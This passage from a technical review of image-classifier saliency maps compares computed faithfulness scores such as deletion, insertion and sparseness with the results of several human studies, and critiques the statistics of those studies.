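The researchers also computed seven scores for the same maps, including deletion and insertion. Monotonicity measures whether the class probability rises in line with the map's values as pixels are restored. Another score is the share of importance inside a box around the object. Entropy and sparseness measure how concentrated the map is, and sensitivity measures how much it changes when the picture changes slightly.

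| Score | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Importance inside the box | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | lower (disputable) | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |

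Guided Backpropagation won four of the seven computed scores, so someone who chose a method by counting wins would have passed over the one that people used best. It may have won a fifth, sparseness, because the researchers may have read that score in the wrong direction. They treat low sparseness as a sign of a concise map, but they computed it with the Quantus software library, which uses a Gini index that is higher for more concentrated maps. The entropy values support this reading, because they show Guided Backpropagation's maps as the most concentrated and Grad-CAM's as the least.

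One weakness of the experiment is that it displayed each method's maps differently, which could account for some of the human results. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps overlaid on the clear photograph, LIME maps overlaid on a faint copy, and Guided Backpropagation maps on their own. The original photograph always appeared above the map, but people with Guided Backpropagation had to match the two by eye. This could matter because the differences in the results were only 2 or 3 points.

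### What twelve classes can show

The researchers also asked whether, within one method, people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Two scores matched people's results fairly well. When the deletion area was 0.1 lower, estimates were 4.3 points closer for Guided Backpropagation and 2.4 points closer for LIME, with no significant effect for Grad-CAM. When 10 percentage points more of the importance fell inside the box, estimates were 1.8 points closer for Guided Backpropagation and 1.4 points closer for Grad-CAM, with no significant effect for LIME.

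Other scores disagreed with the human results for some methods. Better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, as did better monotonicity scores for Guided Backpropagation and steadier maps for Grad-CAM and LIME. More concentrated maps, as measured by entropy, went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation but worse ones for Grad-CAM. By the researchers' reading of the sparseness score, sparser maps went with worse estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but if the score is a Gini index, sparser maps went with better estimates.

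I wouldn't rely on any of these associations, including the favourable ones. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each score has only 12 values per method. The analysis allowed for some people being better at the task than others, but not for some classes being harder. Suppose everyone guesses 75% for every class. They will be 5 points off for a class with an accuracy of 80% and 45 points off for one with an accuracy of 30%, whatever the maps look like. Any score that happens to be low for the second class will then seem to predict bad estimates.

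With about 660 estimates per method, such a coincidence looks highly significant. But if we treat the 12 classes as the independent observations, a correlation has to reach 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also ran 21 of these tests, so we would expect one to be significant by chance even if the analysis had allowed for differences between classes.

### Does it help if the map finds the object?

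Nguyen and colleagues compared computed scores with human results image by image, which gives far more observations. They took 150 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 150 from Stanford Dogs, and measured how well the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps located the object. The first of their three measures was the pointing game. The second was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's marked region and the annotators' box, divided by the area covered by either. The third counted a map as correct if a box around its marked region had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the annotators' box.

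They then correlated each measure with how accurately people had judged the classifier's answers using those maps. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for intersection over union and 0.15 for the box measure. In all other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy between pictures. People often judged an answer correctly although the map had missed most of the object.

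Noise in the human results may hide part of the relationship. The team guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of picture and map, so a picture's accuracy could be the average of two yes-or-no decisions. Random error in either quantity shrinks a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of each measurement's variation that isn't random error. If the map's score has a reliability of 1 and human accuracy has a reliability of only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.22. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the other cases, where the correlations were close to zero and some were negative.

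These correlations also leave out the classifier's mistakes, because the annotators' boxes mark the object named by the correct label. On ImageNet, people with Grad-CAM had much more trouble rejecting wrong answers than accepting right ones. They already accepted most of the right answers, so better maps had little room to improve those decisions.

### Learning to anticipate a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested faithfulness scores against people's predictions of a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers for three experiments and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 people in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They saw no maps while predicting, because a map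 can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

One group never saw maps, and another saw classifier-independent maps. The team measured the usefulness of a method after $K$ examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied them without maps. The overall utility combines the three sessions, and a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

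These are the three experiments from Müller's review. The biased classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and no method helped significantly with the classifier that confused two species of fox. The table gives the results for huskies and leaves, along with a measure of visual similarity explained below:

| Map | Utility, huskies and wolves | Similarity | Utility, leaves | Similarity |
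|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 0.241 | 1.10 | 0.312 |
| Occlusion map | 1.22 | 0.282 | 1.10 | 0.277 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 0.285 | 1.13 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 0.292 | 1.11 | 0.411 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 0.304 | 1.13 | 0.334 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 0.309 | 1.05 | 0.440 |
| Classifier-independent map | 0.95 | – | 1.02 | – |

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores predicted these utilities poorly. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were less useful. Insertion scores were no better at predicting utility, and neither was µFidelity, a score of the same kind as Faithfulness Correlation.

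The evidence shows that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map, but it is too weak to show that faithfulness makes maps less useful. With six methods per experiment, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant. Combining the experiments gives more data points but mixes different networks, whose deletion areas aren't comparable.

The plain gradient tied for last for huskies and tied for first for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine, scattered maps are hard to read when a classifier uses a whole background, but work well when it uses the veins and edges of leaves. If so, no fixed ranking of methods could predict which one will help, even if the ranking measured faithfulness well.

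Visual similarity explained the results better than deletion did. For each method, the researchers took the patches that its maps marked most strongly in the two classes and used a neural network to estimate how alike those patches look to people. For huskies and wolves, lower similarity correlated almost perfectly with higher utility (the rank correlation, calculated from the table, is −0.99). For leaves, the correlation was only −0.26. All the fox maps had a similarity of at least 0.378, which fits the idea that people learn little from a map if the marked parts of both classes look the same. The researchers turned to visual similarity after deletion had failed to explain the results, so this measure needs testing on new classifiers.

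### The same masked faces for people and a network

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, gave people and a network the same kind of task, recognising emotions from photographs of faces. They first revealed only the 5% of pixels that a saliency map ranked highest, then revealed more in steps until 60% were visible. At each step, 62 Mechanical Turk workers said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know.

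People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Ranking the methods by the network's own accuracy on masked faces gave inconsistent results, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what is useful to people. Their earlier preprint, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words, so it probably isn't independent support.

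The human ranking is based on 620 answers at each step, since each worker saw ten faces per method. If the network was tested on only the same ten faces, its ranking is based on ten answers at each step, so it would not be surprising if that ranking were unstable.

The human task also has little to do with understanding the network. Guided Backpropagation draws outlines, and people can recognise a smile from a few lines whether or not the network used them. The experiment shows which masked pictures people can interpret, but a network may need different pixels to reach the same answer.

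### Ratings and hand-drawn masks

People's ratings agree somewhat better with scores based on masks that other people have drawn. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per picture to outline the areas most relevant to the object. They combined the outlines into a mask in which a pixel has a higher value if more people included it. The score of a saliency map $m$ against a mask $h$ with $N$ pixels is

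$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, 200 other people rated how well Grad-CAM maps for VGG-19 explained the animal. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with this score, and 0.268 with the score computed using a plain outline of the whole animal as the mask. The difference is probably not due to chance, because the two scores agree closely with each other ($r$ = 0.896) and a standard test for correlations that share a variable gives a $t$ of about 4. Annotators often chose the animal's face, and raters seem to have wanted the maps to highlight it too.

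The ratings and the masks both measure plausibility, so agreement between them doesn't show whether the maps are faithful. Although they measure the same property, the better score accounted for only 18% of the variation in ratings. Raters were stricter about maps that missed part of the animal than about maps that spilled onto the background, while the score counts both errors equally. They also tended to rate LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the score didn't explain this difference.

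Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found a similar bias when they asked people whether a map matched an object. People were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. Their answers also depended on whether the map was drawn as a heatmap, contour lines or a binary mask. A score computed from the map's values is the same however the map is drawn, so it can't predict this effect.

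### Poor scores or different properties?

The agreement may be weak because the scores measure faithfulness poorly. In the 2025 experiment, Guided Backpropagation ranked first on deletion and last on insertion, although researchers use both to measure faithfulness. Its deletion result is also suspect because its maps for ordinary photographs barely change when a network's weights are random. Blacking out thin, scattered outlines may disrupt a network's prediction even if the network didn't rely on them. Tomsett and colleagues found that such scores can also rank methods differently from one image to the next. Scores with these faults would predict human results poorly even if people benefited greatly from faithful maps.

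Another possible explanation for the weak agreement is that the scores measure faithfulness adequately but faithful maps often don't help people. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of listing all of a network's parameters, which would be completely faithful but useless to a person. They expect the most useful explanations to be somewhat less complete so that they are easier to understand. The HIVE results support this view, since people had trouble reading BagNet's answer from its heatmaps even though the heatmaps are part of its calculation. If this is the main reason, a better measure of faithfulness wouldn't predict usefulness either.

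A correlation between scores and human results can't separate these explanations. Suppose a score is related to usefulness only through faithfulness, and all the relationships are linear. Then

$$r_{\text{score, use}} = r_{\text{score, faith}} \times r_{\text{faith, use}}$$

A correlation of 0.2 between computed scores and human results could come from a score that measures faithfulness poorly and a strong effect of faithfulness on human results (0.2 × 1), from a score that measures faithfulness perfectly and a weak effect (1 × 0.2), or from something in between (0.45 × 0.45). Researchers can't tell which without knowing how faithful the maps are, and they don't know this for ordinary photographs.

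Researchers could test whether computed scores and human results agree by using classifiers whose evidence they know. Like Zhou, Booth and colleagues, they could train many networks on images with planted features and measure how much of each map's importance falls on the feature. They would then compute deletion and insertion scores for the same maps, and ask people who don't know about the feature to predict each network's answers. If the scores didn't correlate with the share of importance on the feature, they would be poor measures of faithfulness. If they did, but people predicted no better with the more faithful maps, greater faithfulness would not have made the maps more useful for prediction.

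The husky experiment comes close to this design. Its classifier relied on snow or grass, and participants saw it give right and wrong answers equally often, so recognising the animal did not help them predict its answers. On average, people predicted 62% of the answers correctly without maps and 82% with Grad-CAM. Maps can therefore be very useful when a classifier relies on something large and easy to name. Measuring how much of each method's maps fell on the background would help show whether the more useful methods were also more faithful, though six methods would be too few for a firm answer.

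Colin and colleagues also describe a study in which Sixt and colleagues generated artificial pictures so that they knew which attributes biased the classifier. People didn't identify these attributes better with explanations than without, but the explanations were counterfactual pictures and concepts, not saliency maps. A version with saliency maps should include both obvious and subtle attributes, because a map could mark a slight change of hue perfectly and people might still not see what was different there.
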